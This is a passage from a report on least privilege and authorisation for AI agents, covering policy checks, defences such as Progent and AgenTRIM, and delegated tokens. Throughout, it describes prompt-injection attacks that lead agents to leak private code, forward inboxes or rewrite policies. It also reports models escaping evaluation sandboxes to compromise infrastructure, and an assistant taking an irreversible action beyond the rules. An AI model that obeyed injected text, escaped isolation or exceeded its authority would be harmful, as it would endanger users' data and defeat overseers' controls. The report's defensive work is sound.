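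A lead agent was much more useful for the computing budget. When it was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic, explicit instructions were enough. Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3% when agents were told to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. A company could also use a coordinator, but it would need to see every user's request, which is a lot of access for one agent.

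### Simulations and real incidents

Most of this evidence comes from simulations that researchers designed to produce trouble. Srinivasan and colleagues set conflicting goals, Paliskara and colleagues made every resource scarce, and Yu and colleagues planted the errors. Neither of the two team studies traced a single fault from agent to agent, so they are better evidence about why groups fail to stop problems than about how often cascades occur. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between simplified tests and real use. The tests could overstate the risk, since an employee might notice a wrong total that would go unnoticed in a simulation, or understate it, since real agents may run for months and share more systems.

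Real cases exist. The AI Village agents had working email accounts and wasted real time, and in AISI's tests some agents used material that others had left online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how, in July 2026, models in the company's internal security evaluations got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The failure spread from one organisation to another, but Anderson cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that it is not yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread between agents.

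These incidents show that agents' failures can spread outside a simulation, but not how often. Companies seldom publish the failures they catch internally, so the public record consists mostly of dramatic ones. A company can work out *b* for its own agents from its records of which ones exchange messages or share files. To estimate *q*, it would have to plant faults at the handoffs, as Reid and colleagues recommend, with all the agents connected as they will be in use.

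## What least privilege means for an agent

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper NIST published for comment in February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The question is hard to answer because the classical rule assumes that both the task and the steps for completing it are known.

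That is reasonable when jobs are stable. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline whose reservation staff can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, while boarding staff can also print the passenger lists for their own flights. These duties hardly change from day to day, so the airline can set the permissions once.

A general-purpose agent's task changes with each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programming assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those tools and that repository would have prevented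 a reported attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. But if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it will need more access than that token gives.

The route can also vary when the task doesn't, as with the report assistant's choice between local and hosted processing.

Organisations mostly fail to apply least privilege even to automated jobs whose steps are written out in advance, and agents make it harder to apply. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 such jobs, called GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

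### Excess authority relative to a plan

One way to repair the definition is to apply it to a plan instead of a job. Let *R*(*p*) be the set of permissions that a plan *p* requires, and let *G* be the set granted to the agent.

- The agent's excess authority is everything in *G* that is not in *R*(*p*).
- The agent is blocked if *R*(*p*) contains any permission that is not in *G*.

Suppose an employer's system can grant the report assistant 11 permissions. Nine are for reading, writing and deleting in each of three folders, only one of which holds the approved records. The other two are for sending the report to the named recipient and disclosing records to a hosted processor. For simplicity, this example has no reviewing agent, and the assistant drafts the report in its prompt without saving a file.

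If the employer grants all 11 permissions, the local plan uses two (reading the approved folder and sending the report) and leaves nine unused. The hosted plan also needs the disclosure permission, so it leaves eight unused.

By this count the hosted plan has less excess authority, even though it gives the records to another company. An administrator could reduce the excess to zero by granting exactly its three permissions. Zhou and Zhang say the mistake is treating one plan's requirements as the task's requirements. They recommend comparing the plans that would do the job well enough before deciding what to grant.

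A better test therefore requires that the grant match *R*(*p*) for a plan that does the job adequately, and that no other adequate plan need only some of those permissions. The local plan passes this test, but the hosted plan fails because the local plan needs only two of the hosted plan's three permissions.

This test doesn't always identify a single best plan. If the local plan also had to read a second, more sensitive folder, neither plan's permissions would contain the other's. Someone would have to decide whether opening that folder is worse than disclosing the approved records to the processor. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs, since different policies could reasonably favour different ones.

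### Why the number of permissions is a poor measure

The local plan leaves nine permissions unused: two to read, three to write, three to delete and one to disclose. Removing the two unused read permissions would cut the total to seven, but the assistant could still delete every folder. Removing only the permission to delete the approved records would leave eight, but might prevent the one loss the company couldn't reverse.

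A small incident from August 2026 shows the difference. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it, which did more harm than it could have done by only reading the timetable.

Weighting permissions is better than counting them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. They present the weights for ranking alternatives and don't claim that the weights estimate losses. The weights don't account for confidentiality, so reading a payroll file scores the same as reading a public web page.

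The scheme protects confidentiality by restricting what an agent can combine. In its example, an agent may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If φ is the share of that combination already present in the session, the scheme multiplies the cost of the agent's extra permissions by 1/(1 − φ). The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are, and the scheme always refuses the third.

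This rule could easily block the report assistant. Its records may be confidential and email is an outside channel, so a single record written by an outsider would complete the combination the rule forbids. The assistant would then need its owner to approve an exception, or a trusted process to clean the material and pass it to a separate session. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule obstructs legitimate work like this.

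### Where an administrator can narrow access

An administrator can narrow an agent's access at five levels, from the tools it sees to the authority it passes on. The administrator can also limit how long access lasts at each level.

| What the administrator narrows | In the report example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The tool list includes reading and email but not deletion | Any use of the email tool |
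| The individual call | The software allows an email only after the review | Emailing the wrong person |
| The call's arguments | The recipient must be the named person, and the folder the approved one | Everything in the records that the assistant opens |
| The data returned | The reading tool supplies sales figures without customers' addresses | Passing the figures to another agent |
| What the agent delegates | The reviewing agent gets the draft but no permission to email | The same access next week |
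| Duration | The permissions lapse once the report has gone out | Use of anything already in the prompt |

Shortening the tool list is the easiest of these steps and one of the weakest. Even without a delete tool, the assistant may be able to delete a file through a command line or another general-purpose tool if its credential still allows deletion. *G* must therefore cover everything the agent can cause through the credentials it can reach, including those its tools hold.

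Much of the table would fit in what Surapani and colleagues call an *authorization envelope*, a record of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation that a task allows. A user who types "summarise and send the report" states a goal but almost none of these limits, so software or a person has to fill them in.

Narrowing the returned data usually takes a separate component. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a user's profile with one long-lived agent and creating a short-lived agent for each task. An agent created to book a trip to Paris would start with no personal information. It would get what it needed through a filter, and the system would discard the agent after the task.

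Parkinson and colleagues propose time-limited grants, or *leases*, that are shorter for more powerful permissions. With their example settings, an agent could hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. In a simulated repair of a failing build, the agent reads the code for six minutes, takes write access for another six and then gives up both permissions. If it had requested both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have held write access more than three times as long.

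Expiry works better for write access than for read access. An agent can't make further changes once its write access lapses, but text it has read stays in its prompt after read access lapses, so the scheme counts sensitive data as present until the system discards the whole session.

### Least autonomy, sandboxing and need-to-know

Least privilege limits what an agent can do, and *least autonomy* limits how much it may decide alone. Sources use these terms inconsistently. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the software security organisation OWASP uses "least agency" to mean granting the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. The *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, defines agency as the range of actions a system may take, and autonomy as how independently it makes decisions. Parisel's "effective autonomy", discussed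 in the previous section, was a set of permissions.

An agent can have very little autonomy and too much authority. Suppose the report assistant must ask a person before every action but holds all 11 permissions. One careless approval could let it delete a folder. Careless approvals are likely. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. An assistant with only the two permissions it needs could work unattended and still satisfy least privilege.

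*Sandboxing* confines an agent to an environment and prevents it from affecting anything outside. It is related to Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of confinement, which lets a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. For example, the assistant could run on a sealed machine with no network connection, from which an employee collects the finished report. If that machine holds the only copies of all three folders and the assistant can delete any of them, it could destroy records it never needed to open, even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

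*Need-to-know* restricts information to those whose work requires it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege, but need-to-know limits only what a principal can learn. An assistant that can read only the approved records satisfies need-to-know, but it has excess authority if it can also overwrite them.

### The usefulness objection

The case for least privilege rests on four premises:

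1. An agent will sometimes attempt actions that its task doesn't require, because of an error, its own improvisation or injected text.
2. An agent can't produce an effect that lies outside its authority.
3. Removing an unneeded permission therefore prevents some harm.
4. Removing it costs the task nothing, because the plan didn't need it.

The AISI incident and the experiments by Yang and colleagues support the first premise well. The second premise holds only if *G* includes everything the agent can cause. Parkinson and colleagues consider this their most demanding assumption, because a tool may hold credentials that nobody has counted. The third follows from the first two, at least over many tasks.

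Critics can reasonably object to the fourth. An agent is useful partly because it can handle unexpected situations, which may require access nobody expected it to need. Suppose the assistant finds that the March figures are missing from the approved folder and are in the second one. If it has a spare read permission, which its original plan did not require, it can finish the report. Otherwise its request is refused. This is a *false denial*, the refusal of an action that the task legitimately required.

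AWS accepts much of this, describing adapting to novel situations as the fundamental value of agents. It concludes that firm limits belong in software outside the agent, but this leaves open how tight those limits should be. ASD and partner agencies are stricter. They advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This avoids the objection mainly by excluding much of the work people want agents to do.

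*Staged grants* are a better reply. The agent starts with few permissions and gets more when it can show a need. Some invented figures illustrate why this helps. Suppose the assistant needs the second folder in 5% of tasks, and a failed report costs $200. Suppose permanent access to the folder leads to misuse in one task in 1,000, at a cost of $5,000. Permanent access then costs an average of $5 per task, compared with $10 for refusing it outright, so the critic is right if those are the only two options.

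Suppose the assistant can now request access, and each wait costs $10. It gets access in 5% of tasks, so waiting costs an average of $0.50 per task. If misuse is possible only in those tasks, it adds an expected $0.25, for a total of $0.75. This assumes the approver can recognise a bad request. If the approver accepts everything, including requests prompted by injected text, the expected cost of misuse rises most of the way back to $5.

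Zhou and Zhang would start by authorising limited exploration, since finding out what a plan needs can take less access than carrying it out. For example, the assistant might list the file names in the second folder and then ask to open one. Parkinson and colleagues have the owner set a small baseline of permissions and a wider outer limit in advance. The agent can borrow permissions between the two, within a budget, without asking a person. The system proposes adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks, and removing permissions that go unused. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that a permission is needed but not that it is safe to hold permanently. For whole deployments, ASD (2026) similarly advises starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges.

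A missing file is fairly good evidence that an agent needs more access. A failed call is much weaker evidence, because the models Yang and colleagues tested often turned to a more powerful tool after a temporary error. An injected instruction can also produce a stream of requests. Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent that was supposed to summarise issues but asked for one private repository after another. Each request used more of the agent's budget than the last, and the budget covered eight. The owner then saw a single request for 22 more, which would look odd to almost anyone. By then the agent had access to eight private repositories, and only the ban on the dangerous combination stopped it from publishing their contents. The researchers chose the settings to show how the scheme works, so the simulation is not evidence of how well the scheme would perform.

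Staged grants also make an agent's access harder to audit. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that an auditor who wants to know whether a user can reach a file must also check whether that user can change the file's access rules. If an agent can borrow permissions, the auditor has to examine the outer limit as well as *G*.

The objection still has some force when a need is urgent and falls outside that limit, such as during an overnight outage when nobody is available to approve a request. An organisation can prepare by letting the agent get temporary read access to more systems, provided it can't send the data out. It should restrict deletion much more tightly. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that authority whose misuse can't be undone should either be off limits or require approval for each use, so a deletion may have to wait until someone is available to approve it, even during an outage.

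## Writing permissions and checking each action

After an organisation decides how much access an agent needs, it has to enforce that limit. It can do this by checking each tool call against a written policy. Ordinary software can make the check because a call has a fixed form: a tool's name and a list of arguments.

### From proposal to result

Suppose the report assistant has finished its report and the model generates a request to email it. In a well-built system, this happens next:

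1. Software around the model intercepts the request before anything runs, and attaches the identity of the agent and of the user it works for.
2. A policy check compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules for this task. It allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.
3. If the check allows the call, the software adds the mail account's credentials, which the model never sees, and passes the call to the mail service.
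4. If the check refuses, the mail service receives nothing. The model gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends a check like this before every tool call. Programmers can often add one without rebuilding the agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does so in Pi, an open-source toolkit for programming agents, using a hook that runs before each call and can cancel it.

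The check has to run outside the model because a model doesn't always follow limits in its prompt, as AISI's follow-up experiment with Mythos 5 showed. Ordinary code returns the same result for the same call, whatever is in the model's context.

The check also has to cover every route to the resource, including general-purpose tools such as a command line. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), described in detail below, shows why this is hard. Users can install it as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those calls too by adding Progent to the agent's code. Zhou and Zhang describe other systems that intercept a browser's web requests or confine whole processes, which catches effects that a check on tool calls may miss. Keeping the credentials with the checking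 software also helps, because a call that bypasses the check then reaches the mail service without a valid login.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent could call but did not, by default, authorise each call. Developers therefore can't assume that their framework does this for them.

### A rule for the report assistant

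A readable set of rules for the report might look like this, assuming an email tool that takes a recipient, a copy list and a body:

```
allow   read_record   when folder is "approved"
allow   send_email    when to is "maria@partner.example" and cc is empty
refuse  everything else
```

The assistant proposes an email to Maria with no one copied and the report as the body. The tool's name matches the second rule and both conditions hold, so the call runs.

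Suppose one of the records contains an injected instruction to send a copy to an outside address, and the model adds that address to the copy list. The name still matches and the recipient is still Maria, but the copy list isn't empty. No rule allows the call, so the check blocks it and returns the reason. The assistant can then retry without the copy and still deliver the report.

The rule's author had to think of including a condition on the copy list. Without it, the check would have applied the rule correctly and still allowed the copy to be sent. The rule also doesn't restrict the body of the email, so the assistant could paste every approved record into its email to Maria.

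### How Progent writes and updates its rules

Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can also specify whether Progent ends the run, asks the user, or returns an error message (the default) after a refusal.

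Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and the list of tools. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the lookup returns the name, the model restricts posting to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

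Progent has to accept the change that the to-do list requires and resist the one requested in the injected email, although a tool returns both as text. It does this by treating additions differently from restrictions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be a proposed replacement.

- If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the update is a *narrowing*, and Progent applies it at once.
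- Otherwise it is an *expansion*, and somebody has to approve it.

Replacing one permitted recipient with another is therefore an expansion, even though the policy still allows only one. Progent compares the policies using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, rather than a language model. The solver looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

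The operator can have a person approve expansions, or set Progent to accept all of them, refuse all of them or apply a separate setting to each tool. An organisation can also write fixed rules that override anything the model drafts.

### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in simulated banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. Researchers record how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's.

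| Model running the agent | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o drafted the policies in all three rows. Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. With GPT-4o, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the policy was drafted once and never updated, so updating reduced successful attacks even when nobody reviewed the expansions. This is probably because only 6% of updates expanded the policy and the rest narrowed it. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

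Progent's effect on ordinary work is less certain. Shi and colleagues found that it left task success about the same or slightly lower without an attack, and raised it under attack. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% task success for the undefended GPT-4o agent in Progent's tests, but concludes from another team's figures that Progent clearly reduced task success. That comparison came out in January 2026, before the revised version of Progent described here, so the revision may have fixed the problem.

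These models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and the gap between their results suggests that newer models may follow fewer injected instructions. But newer models may also be more resourceful after a refusal. Progent's default error message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments", and Yang and colleagues found that agents often turn to a more powerful tool after an error. This is a problem only if the check doesn't cover every route.

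On ASB, another benchmark of injected instructions, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

### Three other sources of rules

*AC4A* models its permissions on those of file systems (Sharma and Grossman, 2026). Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading everything in October 2026. When an agent makes a call, the application works out which resources the call needs, and AC4A subtracts those that the agent's permissions cover. If nothing is left, the call goes ahead. If the report assistant asked for the January to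 March records with permission for only January and February, March would be left and AC4A would refuse the call.

The same permissions also work for agents that operate web pages, where a rule about individual clicks means little. But AC4A relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly, and someone else must choose the permissions. An application may also conservatively subtract less than the permissions cover, which never lets an unauthorised call through but can cause false denials.

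*MiniScope*, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), works out permissions from the agent's plan. Services such as Gmail divide their functions into groups called *scopes*, which outside applications can request. Several scopes may cover the same function, as is the case for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions. MiniScope assigns each scope a weight and finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. If the agent doesn't already have those scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.

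MiniScope weights each scope by the number of functions it allows, which has the same weakness as counting permissions, though Zhu and colleagues note that developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether only one set of scopes has the lowest total weight, and if two sets tie, the choice between them may be arbitrary. MiniScope also starts from a single plan, so it would grant the report assistant's hosted plan exactly what that plan needs without checking whether local processing would be enough.

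When Zhu and colleagues applied MiniScope to real products in 2025, they found six connectors that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission to use 50 functions when its tools required 32. The extra functions could modify and delete email, although the product only let users read it.

*AgenTRIM* changes the list of available tools at every step. Before deployment, Betser and colleagues run the agent in a controlled environment to find out which tools it actually has, then label each tool low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it changes something. During a task, an agent that proposes only low-risk tools can use any low-risk tool. If it proposes only high-risk tools, it gets only the ones it proposed. If it proposes a mixture, it gets the low-risk tools and has to ask for the high-risk ones later. A second model then judges each high-risk call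 against a summary of the task's progress.

The filter alone therefore wouldn't stop an injected request to transfer money, because an agent that proposes the transfer tool gets it. The judge has to refuse the request. Although the judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, it relies on a summary drawn partly from what tools have returned, so an attacker's text may still influence the judge.

| System | What it has to trust | Measured result | Cost |
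|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The user's request, and whoever approves expansions | GPT-4o attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 6% of policy updates needed approval |
| AC4A | Each application's description of its calls | Two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, with no attack rate | False denials if an application is too cautious |
| MiniScope | The services' published scopes, and the user's answers | Permissions with the lowest total cost for each plan | 1–6% more delay, and simulated Gmail users had to confirm 18–60% of requests |
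| AgenTRIM | The risk labels and the judging model | GPT-4o attack success fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, and task success without attacks rose from 71.1% to 77.1% | About 1.85 times the delay and twice the running cost |

The attack success rates for Progent and AgenTRIM are not comparable, even though both come from GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The undefended agents' rates in the two evaluations differed by more than 15 percentage points, far more than the defended agents' rates did.

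AgenTRIM may have refused some legitimate calls even though task success rose. Task success fell substantially when Betser and colleagues removed the progress summaries, which also keep the agent from calling the same tool repeatedly, so the summaries' benefit may be masking some losses from the restrictions. With GPT-4o-mini, task success fell slightly, from 67.4% to 66.0%. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should count false denials directly, along with delay and the burden on users.

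Most of AgenTRIM's failures came from one attack, an instruction to visit a website. The tool for opening web pages only reads, so it was not labelled high-risk and the judge did not check the call. The attack succeeded in about half of the 21 Slack tasks that contained it. Labelling every tool as high-risk would have sent such calls to the judge, but it substantially reduced task success.

### When users write their own rules

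If software has trouble working out what a user wants, the user could write the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, were required by the user's stated goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those goals.

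One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, the model Claude Sonnet 5 had approved some actions in advance and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
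|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. It was also about 14.5 points lower than that of the model-reviewed group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time either.

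The participants mostly put off deciding until the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Only 15 other unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for it, although that rule would not have blocked any required action. They couldn't have known this in advance, and "ask" is a sensible answer to a question about unknown future cases.

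Participants probably approved some of the actions because they wanted them, as they may have with the lounge pass, and one could argue that those actions weren't overreach. This is particularly likely for a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which all 31 people who saw the prompt in the third group allowed. But it doesn't explain every approval, because Yan had asked participants about some of the same actions before the task, and they later approved 24 of 56 that they had said the assistant should never take.

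The study doesn't show why people who wrote rules approved more when asked. They saw prompts only for actions covered by their "ask" rules, and the three designs differed in several ways at once. The day was also simulated, so no real money or messages were at stake. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

Plain-language rules also have a technical weakness, because something has to decide which tools count as "deleting" or "spending", and it can get this wrong. In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 120 tools from their names and descriptions. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that this classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. These errors didn't affect the main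 experiment, which used classifications fixed in advance.

### When a model writes the rules

All of these systems depend on the rules matching what the user meant. If they don't match, a policy check can apply every rule correctly to every call and still enforce the wrong limits.

Models make mistakes when choosing permissions even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a plan and a list of scopes and asked for the least access the plan needed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, and usually granted too much access when they differed. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it in only 20–34%. These results date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, but a model can't recover a limit that the user never stated.

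This problem is much worse if a model drafts the policy from text that an attacker can influence, because the attacker can then alter the policy instead of having to get past it. For example, a line injected into one of the approved records could cause the model to write a policy that allows two recipients for the report, and the check would then approve the second email too.

The designers' main reply is to draft the rules before the agent reads anything untrusted. Progent writes its initial policy from only the user's request and the tool list. *Authority Is Not a String* sets a limit for the whole task before any code repository text or tool output is available, and any sub-agents have to work within that limit. Progent's 2.5% attack rate without updates is good evidence that this approach works when the request itself makes clear what the task needs, as in much of AgentDojo. It would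 work less well for the to-do list, because the list's contents determine the task.

Progent assumes that the user's request is safe, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users paste in text from web pages and emails, which may contain injected instructions. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that derive permissions from the wording of a request, since a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

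When rules have to change during the task, Progent relies on flagging updates that expand the policy. Its drafting model first decides whether a call is likely to require an update without seeing the call's result, so injected text can't trigger an update by itself. If the model then proposes an update that is too broad, the solver detects the expansion, even if injected text has influenced the model. This guarantee covers only whether an update expands the policy. In the to-do example, the approved expansion allowed Slack messages to anyone, and the next update restricted them to the name that the lookup returned. If an attacker had controlled that result, the update could have restricted messages to the attacker's account instead. Progent would have applied that update without asking anyone, because it narrowed the policy.

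MiniScope takes its plan from a model, though it doesn't let the model choose permissions. Zhu and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the agent to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that this requires full access to Gmail. The user sees a surprising permission request and can refuse it. If the user had already granted full access for an earlier task, no request would appear.

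Both systems therefore depend on a person noticing a bad request. A careful reviewer stopped every attack in Progent's tests, but Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that their own rules sent to them for approval. Fewer prompts might help, and Progent rarely prompts the user. But it does so when the agent asks for more access to finish a task, which is when a busy user is most likely to agree.

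Fixed rules written by the organisation avoid this, because neither an injected record nor a tired user can change them. But they have to be general, so an employer can forbid email to anyone outside a list of partners but can't specify in advance that this particular report is for Maria. The user gives that information in the request. The safest arrangement for the report assistant is probably to take the recipient from the user's typed request, fix it in the rule before the assistant opens any records, and refuse any later change to it. The assistant could still ask the user for permission to read another folder, because a wrong approval would do much less harm as long as the report can only go to Maria.

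## Agent identity and delegated authority

A policy check can apply the right rules only if each call identifies the agent making it and whoever the agent is acting for. Many organisations lose this information by letting agents log in as somebody else. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two of its identity specialists, people now commonly share their personal or work credentials with agents.

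### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

If the report assistant uses its user's login, it can open every folder the user can open and email anyone the user can email, so least privilege has failed before the task begins. Accountability also fails, because if the log shows that the user opened the payroll folder, an investigator can't tell whether the person or the assistant did it, and the user can plausibly deny it. NIST considers this a particular problem for financial transactions and health records, where an organisation may have to prove who did what.

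A service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, doesn't solve the problem if several agents share it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers typically embed a long-lived credential for such an account in a configuration file, with permanent permissions that nobody reviews. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, gives the example of an invoice agent with broad access to financial systems. Prompt injection leads the agent to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments under a shared technical account.

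The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and record whom it is acting for. The log can then show that the report assistant opened a record on behalf of a particular user, and an administrator can disable the assistant without locking the user out. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's *own rights*, which an administrator grants it directly, from its *delegated rights*, which it exercises for somebody else.

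SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying software, can give an agent its identity. A running program proves what it is to an identity service and receives a signed document that is valid for minutes, so there is no permanent password to leak.

It is less clear what the identity should belong to. Booth and colleagues asked in February 2026 whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a persistent identity for the agent and a separate one for each running copy, with a record of the code and model versions. This seems sensible because an agent may keep its name but behave differently after someone replaces its model.

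What it means to identify an AI agent was still an open question in late 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a San Francisco meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent means for the person it represents. If an agent has a stable identity tied to one person, online services could use it to track that person. This is probably a bigger concern for consumers than for employees using a company's systems.

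### Tokens with a scope, an audience and an expiry

The usual way to give software limited access is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without handing over a password. The user signs in to an authorization server, which issues the application a signed *token*. For the report assistant, the token's contents might look like this:

```
subject    the user
actor      report-assistant
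audience   mail-service
scope      email.send
expires    17:00 today
```

The token's *subject* is the person whose authority the assistant is using, and its *actor* is the assistant. The *scope* limits what kind of operation the token allows, and the *audience* is the service it is meant for. The mail service checks the signature and these limits before it accepts a request. If the assistant presents the same token to the records service, that service should refuse it because the audience is wrong.

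An API key, a fixed string that many services accept in place of a login, usually has none of these limits. NIST argues that static keys give broad access and don't prove identity, since anyone who obtains one can use it. Agents make leaks more likely because they carry keys between tools and networks, and people often leave keys unprotected in logs and configuration files. Any holder can also use many OAuth tokens. An extension called DPoP requires the sender to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. DPoP wouldn't help if injected text misled the assistant, because the assistant already has both the token and the key.

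The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth. Zhou and Zhang describe them as standardising coarse-grained scopes and how the two ends of a connection authenticate. This saves developers from inventing a separate login for every tool. A common protocol can't easily define finer scopes, because a field like "recipient" applies to a mail service but not to a weather service. Each server therefore defines its own scopes, and a scope like *email.send* doesn't specify a recipient.

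NIST cautions that moving from keys to modern tokens doesn't by itself solve the problem of broad access, and that agents will make the problem worse. Even a tightly restricted agent might find a forgotten credential and use it to get more access.

A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry structured details such as a recipient. This helps only if something checks them. If a correct policy allows email only to Maria but the token carries only *email.send*, the mail service will validate the token and still accept any recipient. Zhou and Zhang require that every effect the credentials and checks allow, described in the policy's terms, be one the policy allows. To meet this requirement, the token could name the recipient, or a policy check could enforce the recipient before the request reaches the mail service.

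### Passing authority to another agent

The report assistant has to delegate part of its authority to the reviewing agent. The basic rule is that what the recipient receives must be contained in what the sender holds. If *D*(*x*) is the authority that *x* holds for this task, then:

*D*(reviewing agent) ⊆ *D*(assistant) ⊆ *D*(user)

| Principal | Authority for the report | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|
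| User | Read all three folders, share documents, email anyone | The user changes jobs |
| Report assistant | Read the approved folder and the draft, share the draft with the reviewing agent, email the report to Maria | The report has gone out |
| Reviewing agent | Read the draft | One hour after it receives the draft |

The assistant can't give the reviewing agent access to the payroll folder because it doesn't have that access itself. Each agent receives only permissions held by whoever delegated the task to it, so no agent can receive more authority than the user had, however long the chain.

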